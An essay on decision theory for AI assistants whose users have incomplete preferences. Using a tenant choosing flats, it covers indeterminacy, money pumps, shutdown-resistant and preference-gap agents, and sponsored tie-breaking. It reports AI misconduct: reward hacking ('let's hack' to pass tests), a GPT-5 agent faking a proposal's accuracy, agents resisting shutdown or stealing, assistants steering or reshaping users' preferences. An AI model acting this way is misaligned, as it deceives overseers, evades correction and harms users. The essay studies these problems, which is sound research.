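2. Now improve the two losing faces. The face that costs four matchsticks also brings four marbles, and the face that costs four marbles also brings four matchsticks. Mira should prefer this improved die to what she has.
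3. Two faces of the improved die now bring exactly four marbles and differ only in matchsticks, by a loss of four or of none. Together they are worth four marbles and a loss of two matchsticks. The other two faces are worth four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles in the same way.
4. Those are the two prizes of the Hard Game, so Mira should like the game exactly as much as the improved die. She should therefore prefer it to what she has.

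Steps 1 and 4 use the Independence axiom. Anyone whose preferences fit a set of utility functions satisfies this axiom, so under the multi-utility theorem, Mira is committed to playing.

The tenant faces the same problem over flat C. She does not prefer A or B to C, yet a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 4.0 at every weight, and C scores only 3.9. An assistant that follows unanimity over expected utilities must toss the coin rather than rent C, even though she would prefer neither result to C. Counting the toss as an option also removes most of the disagreement between the four rules. The toss beats C at every weight, so maximality rejects C too. Its worst score is 4.0 and its largest regret is 0.4, so maximin and minimax regret also rank it above C.

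Lederman is not satisfied with that answer, because he wants an explanation of why someone would have to value a gamble for anything besides its prizes. He thinks the best available explanation requires "better" to be complete but vague. At every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, at least one of A and B is better than C. On Broome's view, it is therefore already definite that one of them is better, but not which one, and this makes a preference for the toss seem less strange. That explanation is not available if A and B are on a par with C, as Chang would probably hold.

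The alternative is to give up Independence. Lederman shows that Negative Dominance is consistent with a fairly strong theory that keeps stochastic dominance and uses expected values whenever the person can rank all of a gamble's prizes. An assistant built on that theory would take the bonus in Hare's case and could still rent C. Lederman doesn't choose between the two answers because he cannot explain why Independence would fail for someone as calm about risk as Mira.

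The case for the toss is stronger when a system makes many similar choices. Suppose a housing charity lets its assistant pick 100 flats for the charity's own use and cares only about the total location and space it gets. Fifty flats like A and fifty like B give it 400 points for location and 400 for space. A hundred flats like C give it 390 for each, which is worse however the charity weighs location against space. The single tenant gets only one flat, so she never receives these totals.

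### When it is indeterminate what one ought to do

Even without C, the assistant has to get from "either A or B" to one set of keys. Williams asks how anyone can do this when the facts do not settle what they should do. His example in *Indeterminate Oughts* is a voter who remembers exactly what she said to a candidate at a party, but whose words were a borderline case of a promise. Telling her to keep her promise if she made one gives her no guidance. He thinks choices between very different goods, such as donating to a homeless charity or an arts charity, can be indeterminate in the same way.

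In his main example, Alpha will enter a machine and Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. He can pay a little now so that Omega becomes rich, or spend the money on a party.

| Alpha's choice | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing would have an expected value of −40, so he should invest. But he already knows that no fact settles the question, and indeterminacy does not provide probabilities for averaging the columns.

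Williams's rule *Caprice* permits an act if it is best on at least one admissible way of making things precise (an admissible precisification). The rule is E-admissibility applied to indeterminacy. It allows Alpha to invest or refuse, and the assistant to rent A or B. Williams then adds *Randomize*, which gives each act a chance equal to the share of admissible precisifications that recommend it. If equal lengths of the tenant's range count equally, the assistant would pick A over B half the time and A+ over B about 65% of the time. Williams likes this inconstancy because someone who always refused would be treating Omega as a stranger, and someone who always invested would be treating him as Alpha. Similarly, an assistant that always chose A would be treating location as the more important good.

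Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to flip a coin. Flipping a coin is a further option for Alpha, worth 55 if Omega is Alpha and −95 if he isn't. It is best in neither case, so Caprice forbids it, although Alpha may still pick one of the other two options at random. The distinction may be sound for people, who can simply pick an option. It is harder to apply to a program, which usually picks at random by calling a random number generator and acting on the result.

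Adam Elga found a problem with randomising when the person can wait. Suppose Alpha could earn one extra unit by deciding five minutes later. He knows that he will then pick at random, so waiting is worth 56 if Omega is Alpha, less than the 100 from investing now. If Omega is somebody else, waiting is worth −94, less than the −90 from refusing now. Under the rule, he should not wait, even though either choice would earn him one more unit if he made it after waiting. Williams accepts that Alpha should wait and looks for ways to revise the rule. An assistant that expects to pick at random tomorrow could undervalue a small discount for waiting for the same reason.

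Caprice also has a simpler fault, which appears if the assistant chooses between B and two other flats.

| Flat (location, space) | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (9.5, 0.5) | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| B | 4.4 | 3.6 |

B ties for best at a weight of 0.4, so Caprice allows it. But the (8, 2) flat is just as good at 0.4 and better at every higher weight, so nobody has a reason to rent B instead. Adding a preference for flats that are best at every weight would not rule out B, because none of the flats on this list meets that condition.

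One repair keeps Caprice but removes any option if another is at least as good at every weight and better at some. This excludes B here and C from the original list. A more permissive repair allows every option that passes that test, even if it is never best. It lets the assistant hedge by renting C, but it also allows much worse compromises. A flat scoring 3.7 for both location and space beats A by 0.1 at a weight of 0.4 and loses to it by 0.7 at 0.6. With the weights swapped, the same is true against B. Adding up each flat's scores at all the weights would exclude this flat, but that again averages over reward functions, which requires the common scale that the tenant's preferences lack.

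Coin tosses let a developer exclude poor compromises without a common scale. The toss between A and B beats the (3.7, 3.7) flat at every weight. In general, when scores are linear in the weight, every option is either best at some weight or beaten at every weight by some toss, possibly one with uneven odds. So a developer who accepts expected utilities can drop any option that another flat or a toss beats, remove ties like B's, and avoid choosing between maximality and E-admissibility. A developer who accepts Negative Dominance instead should leave C on the list.

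### Chang's proposal to ask at hard choices

Once the assistant has cut the list to A and B, it could ask the tenant to choose. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and ask for human input when they face one. People already supervise machines in other ways, for instance by approving a weapon's target or by answering questions when a learner is unsure of its reward function. Under Chang's proposal, the machine would ask because of how the options compare, so it would ask even if it were sure of all the facts.

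Chang's reason is that a coin toss is never "intrinsically permissible" between options on a par, meaning that the relation between the options never makes it permissible. Saving time might still excuse a toss, but that reason would not come from the relation. She thinks arbitrary selection is always intrinsically permissible, however, if the options are incomparable, if the machine is uncertain which is better, or if a vague concept leaves the matter open. So if Broome is right that the gap between the tenant's flats is vagueness rather than parity, the assistant may toss a coin even on Chang's view.

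Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang said that a person facing a hard choice can *commit* to an option or *drift* into it. When she commits, she puts herself behind some feature of the option, which makes it more valuable for her. If she is choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry as partners, committing to Harry makes him the best partner for her, but if she only drifts into the relationship, he remains on a par with the other two. Chang argues that a machine that only predicted the commitment would become misaligned, because the values it relies on would not exist without the person's act.

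If this is right, an assistant should record more than the tenant's answer. She may have chosen A as a commitment to living near the centre, or she may have picked it arbitrarily. The assistant could narrow her range to weights above 0.5 if she was making a commitment, but otherwise it should leave the range unchanged. It could ask whether she wants the choice to guide later ones, though people may not always know.

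Chang is trying to build such a system. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, the logician Kit Fine and others, funded by a UK government grant for AI safety. In recruitment, their model would flag two differently qualified candidates who are on a par and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most in this case. The answer would decide the hire and change the algorithm for later hires. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to take people through their own hard choices and draw out possible commitments. The project lasts one year and uses toy models, so it tests the idea more than a product. Letting one committee's answer change the algorithm is risky, since a commitment made for one post may not suit the next.

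Wang objects that Chang does not say which kinds of AI she means or why a machine that chooses for us must recognise hard choices, given that people have long relied on ordinary algorithms that cannot. He also argues that handing hard choices back to people can be too slow. A self-driving car may face many hard trade-offs between safety and progress on a single journey, and leaving them all to the driver would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents. He expects similar problems in automated trading, healthcare and war. His own ensemble has the drawback of needing extra resources.

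These are good objections to asking at every gap, but they are weak in the tenant's case because she has days to answer and the assistant needs to ask only about flats it has not already ruled out. The car's developer could ask people beforehand which trade-offs they would accept in broad types of situation, and use stakes-dependent deferral so that the car asks live questions only when a decision is serious and there is ample time to answer.

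### Choosing without an answer

If the tenant can't be reached, or replies that she has no preference, the assistant can pick at random. This is fast and uses few resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. He thinks it is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but often seems unfitting for a choice as grave as the one Sartre's student faced. Chang would object to flipping a coin even for the holiday. Wang also worries that a random pick breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility. He admits that this matters only if an AI system can be accountable, which most philosophers doubt. In the tenant's case, the people who built or run the assistant can answer for the decision to randomise and for the list it picked from, if they keep a record of both.

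Another simple policy is to keep the status quo unless something is determinately better. A tenant who lives in B would stay there when A+ comes on the market, but would move to the flat with scores of 9 and 2. This spares her pointless moves and suits actions that are hard to undo. But two tenants with the same preferences could end up in different flats just because they started in different places, and whoever sets the starting point gains influence over the result. The policy also doesn't help someone without a home choose between A and B, since both are determinately better than having no flat. It can also conflict with unanimity over expected utilities. If the tenant lived in C, the policy would keep her there, even though a coin toss between A and B would have a higher expected score at every weight.

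Finally, the system could form its own preference. Wang distinguishes picking an option from *resolving* a hard choice, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. If Sartre's student had come to prefer joining the Free French through deliberation, he would have changed who he was, which a coin toss would not have done. Wang argues that AI agents face a *resolution problem*, because no known technology lets them revise their objectives as people do. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only within higher-level learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Williams describes a more modest kind of resolution for people, in which someone forced to act makes a genuine judgement, even though its basis is arbitrary.

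Wang leaves open whether developers should try to solve the resolution problem. A solution could help when nobody has time to answer and a random pick seems wrong. But a system that can change its objectives may change them for the worse, and its decisions would become harder to explain. Perhaps people should also make some value trade-offs themselves, even if a machine could make them well.

That last reason is especially strong in value learning. Suppose the assistant deliberates and settles on a weight of 0.55. It now clearly prefers to rent A, but that preference is its own, and the tenant's range still runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If it records 0.55 in its model of her, it will treat a later request for B as a mistake. An assistant that picks A at random can offer less justification for its choice, but it has no new weight to confuse with hers.

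## Can an agent with preference gaps be led into a sure loss?

A single arbitrary choice between two unranked flats does the tenant no harm, but a series of them can. Suppose the assistant has secured A+ for her, and a landlord offers to swap it for B. She has no preference between the two, so the assistant may accept. A week later the landlord offers to swap B for A, and the assistant may accept again for the same reason. If it accepts both swaps, she ends up with A when she could have kept A+, which scores 0.2 to 0.3 points higher at every weight in her range.

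The landlord can even make money from this. The tenant prefers A+ to A, so the assistant would pay a small fee to get A+ back, and the landlord could then start again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

The best-known money pumps exploit circular preferences. In Thoma's example, someone who ranks small, medium and large flats in a circle will pay a little for each swap and end up with her original flat and less money. The tenant's preferences permit her trades but, unlike circular preferences, don't require them. If the assistant tosses a coin at each offer, the tenant ends up with A one time in four.

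### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality. He finds the arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, while for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. His argument for completeness has the same structure as the landlord's offers. It needs assumptions that go beyond the tenant's preferences:

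- If she prefers neither of two options, she may choose either.
- What she may choose depends only on the options she can still reach, not on what she has already turned down.
- Rational preferences never let someone trade her way to something worse than she could have kept for free.

Together these imply that something is wrong with the tenant's preferences, and the gap is the obvious candidate. But she could also have kept A+, so the fault might lie in her trades instead. Gustafsson adds principles of precaution to build a version in which the loss is unavoidable. Roughly, these require a person to avoid any position from which she might go on to lose and could not gain. Holding B is such a position, because the tenant might later swap it for A, and even if she keeps B, it is not better than A+. Critics find this too cautious, since she could take B and keep it.

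### Remembering what one gave up

Some AI safety researchers infer from money-pump arguments that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, often citing "coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects that label in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem, but it only describes agents whose preferences already satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents will satisfy the axioms, but they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. These researchers also turn a philosophical claim about what rationality requires into a prediction about what advanced systems will do.

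The assumption that the past doesn't matter is the easiest to give up. The assistant can adopt a policy of refusing any option worse than one it gave up earlier. After swapping A+ for B, it refuses A, so the landlord's scheme fails.

This is a form of *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against it. Suppose two tenants both live in B and are both offered A, but only one of them gave up A+ to move there. Under the policy, one may accept and the other must refuse, although they have the same preferences and the same options. That may be a flaw in a theory of rationality, but Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, answers that it matters little to an AI designer, who needs only a system that can stick to a plan. Such systems are clearly possible.

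The policy requires a memory of past offers, so the landlord could still succeed if a different assistant handled each swap and they kept no shared record. It is also too strict as it stands. If B floods after the tenant moves in, A becomes determinately better than B, yet the policy still rules out A because A is worse than A+, even though A+ is no longer available.

### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen avoids the second problem with a rule that judges whole plans, including what to do if B floods. At each point the agent lists the plans still open to it. It removes any plan that is worse than another, then any plan exactly as good as one it has removed, and so on. It also drops any surviving plan that another surviving plan beat at an earlier stage. It may then follow any plan that is left.

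When the landlord's offers begin, the assistant can plan to end with A+, B or A. It rules out A because A+ is better, and A stays ruled out after the first swap. The assistant may therefore keep A+ or end with B. The rule also stops it from missing sure gains. If the tenant holds A, and the assistant knows it can swap A for B and then B for A+, it must not leave her in A.

Petersen proves that the preferences of an agent following this rule never force it into a sure loss, and that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would permit it. The main step in the proof shows that a plan acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and that any continuation acceptable later was acceptable at the start.

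The result holds even if the agent's preferences are incomplete or not fully transitive, as long as no circle of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference. It also covers plans that depend on chance, provided the chances don't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. A version of the rule in which the agent reasons backwards from the final choices removes that condition. An agent that is wrong about its future options can still regret a choice, whether or not its preferences are complete.

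### Does the agent end up with an exact weight anyway?

Critics reply that the agent escapes the money pump only by behaving as if its preferences were complete. After swapping A+ for B, it always keeps B when offered A, just as it would if it preferred B to A. Petersen calls this effect *trammelling*.

Any single history does fit an exact weight. A tenant with a weight of 0.45 would want the assistant to take B over A+ and then keep B over A, since B scores highest of the three at that weight. But no exact weight predicts everything the assistant might do. It could also have kept A+ at the start. A weight of about 0.47 would allow both choices, because A+ and B tie there, but it would force the assistant to choose B+ over A+, whereas Petersen's rule lets it take either.

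The critics' case is stronger when the results of several choices add up. Suppose the housing charity needs two flats and cares only about their total location and space. Its assistant knows in advance that it will choose between A and B+, then between A+ and B.

| Flats chosen | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A+ | 7.4 | 8.25 | 9.1 |
| A, then B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
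| B+, then A+ | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| B+, then B | 9.1 | 8.25 | 7.4 |

A and B together score less than B+ and A+ at every weight, so the rule excludes that pair. If the assistant takes A first, it must take A+ next, although the charity has no preference between A+ and B. Each of the other three pairs is best at one of the weights shown, so whichever pair the assistant picks, some exact weight would explain it. The same is true if it makes these two choices a hundred times. If no alternative scores higher than a selection at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, that selection is best at some exact weight in that range.

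A system that plans many choices together, with results that add up, may therefore be indistinguishable from one with an exact weight. But that weight results from arbitrary choices, and another run could have produced a different one. A developer who inferred it from the assistant's record would learn nothing about what the charity wants. The tenant needs only one flat, so they have no such reason to choose as if they had an exact weight.

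Petersen accepts that some trammelling occurs when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the assistant chose B over A+ without knowing that someone would later offer A. If it then refuses A to avoid a loss, its earlier choice has settled the comparison between A and B, which the tenant's preferences leave open.

He proves that this effect has a limit for agents whose options fall into separate classes, where each option is ranked against every other option in its class and against none outside it. However many choices such an agent faces, it can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. The tenant's flats do not fall into such classes. The flat with scores of 9 and 2 beats both A and B, so all three would have to be in the same class, but A and B are not ranked against each other. The limit on trammelling therefore does not apply to her, though Petersen's proof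 that gaps need not cause sure losses does.

### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation at all?

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines the wider argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. The argument assumes that an agent violating any of the axioms is open to a sure loss, and that advanced AI will not be open to one. Bales argues that both premises are false, and that the conclusion would not be useful anyway because it tells us nothing about how such systems will behave.

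The claim that violating any of the axioms leads to a sure loss fails for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of some outcome, which is odd but not a sure loss. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict AI behaviour, so his objection differs from Thornley's.

He also doubts that developers or competition would make a system fully immune. Company boards operate in highly competitive markets, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. An agent that is exploitable in theory also loses nothing unless somebody exploits it. The landlord would have to know about the tenant's gaps, want to exploit them and have the right flats to offer. If he only wanted her money,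 he could conceal the damp in B, and complete preferences would not protect her. Making a system immune would also take effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and exact expected utility calculations become intractable when a system describes the world in enough detail.

Finally, any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if we choose the utilities to fit. For example, we could describe the landlord's victim as someone who most wants A+ this week, B next week and A the week after. Expected utility theory makes predictions only once we know something about the system's goals.

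Bales still accepts a weaker conclusion, that pressure against exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations that they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. That seems right, and the pressure might be strong for an assistant that deals with landlords' own AI agents. But a system can also avoid sure losses by following a rule like Petersen's, which leaves the gaps in its preferences unfilled.

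### Agents with gaps by design

Thornley wants developers to create preference gaps deliberately, to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. Theorems by him and others show why it is hard to prevent this resistance in agents with complete preferences. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, any slight improvement to either makes the agent prefer it. The agent then has a reason to resist shutdown if the long life was improved, or to seek shutdown if the short one was. If the agent instead has a preference gap between the two lives, it still prefers neither after a slight improvement, like the tenant choosing between A and B.

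He calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory* and measures its length by the number of steps before shutdown. His agents have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

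Suppose such an agent cares only about making paperclips, and people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to live longer.

| | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

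An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it does.

The theorem behind this assumes that an agent has no preference between gambles that share no possible length of life. It also assumes that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability among outcomes between which it has no preference, much as a customer happy with any flavour of ice cream has no reason to bribe the seller. The agent therefore never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. If it also never picks an option when it prefers another available one, it never resists shutdown when some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every possible length of life and better for at least one.

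Thornley thinks this covers almost every situation, because resisting uses time, energy and computing power. But the agent might happen to build its factory on top of the only shutdown button, or it might build a robot in advance that will resist on its behalf only if a coin lands heads. He expects such exceptions to be rare or easy to guard against.

Under further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing she does can affect when she will die. She would still make long-term investments, but she might also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent steals $2 for its user when it could earn $1 legally, even though the theft makes early shutdown 99% likely and will probably cost the user a further $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to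 care about the law.

To train preference gaps into an agent, a developer gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and prevents it from observing or remembering its earlier choices of length. Its best strategy is then to vary the length at random. Thornley reports that this worked well when he and his co-authors tested it on simple reinforcement-learning agents. The tests show that training can produce the required random choices, but they are much weaker evidence about systems that understand what shutdown is and can plan around it.

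Thornley argues that a competent agent's preferences will be complete over the options it meets in use, because the agent gives every length of life at least a small probability whatever it does. If so, a money pump that relies on preference gaps won't work on it. But his agents violate the Independence axiom, and Gustafsson also offers a money pump against agents that violate it. An agent might therefore change its own preferences to avoid being exploited. Thornley concedes this, but he expects such changes to be difficult and burdensome for the agent and easy for people to notice.

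### Designed gaps and the tenant's gaps

The gap between A and B is a fact about the tenant, or about the reasons that apply to her, and the assistant can be mistaken about it. A developer chooses the gaps in Thornley's agents for safety reasons, regardless of what the user wants. The user may care a lot about whether an agent keeps running until it finishes a job.

The tenant's gaps are also limited in size. A large enough improvement in location makes a flat better than B, but no improvement of any size makes Thornley's agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. For his agents, having no preference between two options means choosing randomly between them, while a tenant who chooses differently on different days may have a weight that is exact each day but changes from day to day.

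An assistant could have both kinds of gap, with the tenant's range of weights guiding its choices among lives of equal length. Thornley's proof that his agents maximise expected utility would no longer apply, because it assumes complete preferences within each length. The argument about shutdown would still apply, but it might cover fewer situations. For example, if resisting shutdown changed the flat the assistant could get from A+ to B, the two outcomes would be unranked, so resisting would no longer count as making the outcome worse.

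## How could a strong optimiser exploit what its target leaves open?

An assistant that remembers what it gave up can stop a landlord from exploiting the tenant's preference gaps with a money pump. Stopping the assistant itself from exploiting them is harder, because it decides which flats she sees and which questions she answers, and a strong optimiser can search far more options than she could check.

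Exploiting what a target leaves open differs from ordinary reward hacking, in which people have a definite aim and the reward misstates it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The aim can be clear even when the instruction is vague. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a GPT-5 agent was asked to get a proposal accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, which was clearly wrong even without a theory of preference gaps. But if the tenant is undecided between A and B and the assistant rents her A, it has not failed at any definite aim.

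### Goodhart's law without true values

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people want once they start optimising it. In *Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner gives the example of a trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring her. The dolphins learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The trainer wants a clean pool, so she can compare the number of pieces with the state of the water.

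Arguments about value learning often assume that people have true values, that the learner has an approximation to them, and that strong optimisation finds the outcomes where the two differ most. Steiner denies that there are true values to compare with. A learner has to choose a model of a person before it can infer what she wants, and several models may fit her equally well. In this relative version of Goodhart's law, we can only compare inferred values with other inferred values. Optimisation then does damage by finding outcomes that score very well on one reasonable model and badly on others.

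The tenant's admissible set is a simple case, with one model for each weight on location. Some outcomes are bad on every model, so giving up the idea of true values does not make every outcome acceptable. Steiner also considers it bad behaviour for a system to model people in a way they would object to, or to settle conflicts between models in a way they dislike. Those judgements depend on people's preferences about how a system should interpret them, which the system must also infer, and Steiner accepts this circularity. An epistemicist would insist that the tenant has one true weight, but if no inquiry can find it, the assistant can still only compare models.

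### Going to extremes

Suppose the assistant can have a flat built for the tenant. It can choose any scores for location and space that add up to at most *R*, and a stronger optimiser has a larger *R*. With a weight of 0.6 on location, the best flat is (*R*, 0), which scores zero for space. With a weight of 0.4, which is just as admissible, that flat scores 0.4*R*, a third less than the 0.6*R* that (0, *R*) would score.

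Now suppose that the squares of the two scores must add up to at most *R*². The best flat at a weight of 0.6 then has scores of about (0.83*R*, 0.55*R*). At a weight of 0.4, that same flat does almost as well as the best flat for that weight.

| Limit on the flat | Best flat at *w* = 0.6 | Its score at *w* = 0.4 | Best score at *w* = 0.4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to *R* | (*R*, 0) | 0.40*R* | 0.60*R* | 33% |
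| Squares add up to *R*² | (0.83*R*, 0.55*R*) | 0.67*R* | 0.72*R* | 8% |

The tenant's range is equally wide in both cases, so we can't judge how dangerous it is from its width alone. The difference comes from how much space the assistant must give up for each extra point of location. Under the first limit, it always gives up one point of space, so if the exchange is worth making once, it is worth making until no space is left. Under the second limit, each extra point of location requires giving up more space than the last, and the assistant stops when that amount reaches 1.5 points.

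Indeterminacy is dangerous when an optimiser can keep trading one good for another at a rate that makes the trade a gain under some admissible weights and a loss under others. For the tenant, those are rates between about 0.67 and 1.5 points of space per point of location. A constant rate outside that range does not cause this problem. If gaining a point of location meant giving up two points of space, for example, putting everything into space would be best under every admissible weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

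A stronger optimiser loses the same share but a larger amount. Under the first limit, the loss is 1.6 points if *R* is 8 and 16 points if *R* is 80.

The range may also stop making sense for extreme options. The tenant's answers concerned flats with some space and a tolerable location. Instead of adding the two scores, a learner could multiply them and take the square root. At a weight of 0.5, a (5, 3) flat scores 4.0 by addition and 3.9 by multiplication, so ordinary flats would hardly distinguish the two models. An (8, 0) flat scores 4 by addition and 0 by multiplication. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to hope for extremely good outcomes among the strange ones where models of our preferences disagree. The idea that we have preferences starts to break down there, which is a reason to avoid them.

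The assistant could therefore limit itself to flats of the kinds people already rent, or search less hard for the highest score. It could also hedge, for example by choosing a flat with half of *R* for each good. Under the first limit, that flat is never more than a sixth below the best attainable score. However, minimax regret and similar hedging rules again require a common scale when they compare losses in points. All these safeguards give up whatever an unusual option would have offered. Steiner admits that this is a heavy loss if people want AI to make very large changes to the world. A commenter on the essay adds that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies.

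### A hidden tie-breaker

Suppose a landlord who owns flats like A pays the assistant's developer £50 for each one the assistant lets. The assistant never rents anybody a determinately worse flat, but whenever a tenant has a preference gap between one of the landlord's flats and another flat, it picks the landlord's. Each choice is permissible, and no tenant can show that she should have had the other flat.

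The pattern is still objectionable. The landlord could have taken the £50 off the rent, and A at a lower rent is determinately better for the tenant than A. The developer has sold a choice that belonged to the tenant and kept the money. Other landlords lose business for reasons unrelated to their flats. And a client that needs many flats, like the housing charity, can end up with a worse overall result even if each pick is permissible on its own.

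AI systems consistently favour certain brands, though not necessarily because anyone pays for it. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek with 207 questions. All three kept recommending the same brands whichever group the user belonged to and however the question was worded. Those recommendations may be right if the brands are better. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) controls for quality and finds that a favoured brand wins almost every time when the products are otherwise identical, but that any difference in quality ends this dominance.

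Those products were exactly tied. A preference gap would allow more favouritism, because the assistant could keep choosing A even after B had improved slightly.

The payment can also affect what the assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant whose platform chooses which product feature to ask about. The user answers truthfully, and the recommender follows her answers without knowing who the sponsor is. She can still end up with a worse product because she wasn't asked about the feature that mattered more to her. The landlord's assistant could do the same by asking only about location. The simulated user has a definite preference that the recommender doesn't know about, rather than a gap in her preferences, and the paper makes no claim about real shoppers. But a tenant with a gap could be steered in the same way, and her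 answers would then look like evidence that she cares most about location.

Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short prompt asking for a table removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve language models tested, although it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs policymakers' attention. A table of flats would show the tenant that she has a choice to make, but if she left that choice to the assistant, the landlord could still benefit.

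A better safeguard is to settle gaps with a random device that the developer does not control, and to record every gap and its result. If the device is fair, the landlord's flats should win 20 gaps in a row only about once in a million times. A smaller bias is much harder to detect. An auditor would need about 600 gaps to have an 80% chance of catching a landlord who wins 55% of them, with the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. The auditor also has to check which pairs really are gaps, since an assistant could record a rival flat as unranked when it is determinately better. Random picks also rule out good tie-breakers along with bad ones, such as a tenant's wish to support a local landlord.

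### How much discretion is there already?

The people who label training data also settle cases that their instructions leave open. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude *alignment discretion* and measure it in two public datasets of human comparisons between chatbot answers. They had GPT-4o judge which answer better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The principles are in *consensus* if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They are in *conflict* if two favour different answers, and in *indifference* if none favours either.

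The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs. When the principles were in consensus, the human label still contradicted them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset. In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the figure was 14% to 20%, depending on whether the label was for safety, helpfulness or overall preference.

Buyl and colleagues also ranked the principles by how often each prevailed over each of the others when they conflicted, much as chess ratings rank players. Human annotators put rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism near the top, and being helpful near the bottom, although no principle always prevailed. A reward model they trained on Anthropic's dataset ordered only 14% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. A language model trained with reward models of this kind ordered 71% of the pairs differently, compared with 69% before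 the training, so the training did little to pass on the annotators' priorities.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement. It went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but it had defined the consensus itself, and some of the apparent human errors may be its own. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) also disputes the label "discretion", because an annotator who rejects the answer that the principles clearly favour has misread or ignored them.

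The study by Buyl and colleagues shows how much room there may be for a hidden tie-breaker in the landlord case. They did not look for a party who benefits, so the study does not show that anyone is using that room. A conflict between principles also need not be a gap. But an auditor could use their method to record which landlord is favoured in each gap, as the researchers recorded which principle won each conflict.

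### Changing the person

An optimiser can also settle what its target leaves open by changing the tenant's preferences. Her weight would end up at 0.57 after a month of neighbourhood walks and at 0.44 after a month of measuring rooms. Suppose the assistant will rent her the (9, 2) flat in either case, and its goal is to maximise the flat's score at whatever weight she ends up with. That score is 6.0 after the walks and 5.1 after the measuring, so the assistant gains 0.9 points by sending her on walks, although she gets the same flat.

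Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, provide the terms for this problem. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions reveal but do not determine. It is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, from any point in the process,

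Σ*ₕ* P(*h* | π) *e*(*h*) is the same for every policy π,

where *h* is a complete history of actions and observations and *e*(*h*) is the average reward function that the process assigns after that history. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

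| What the child expects | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

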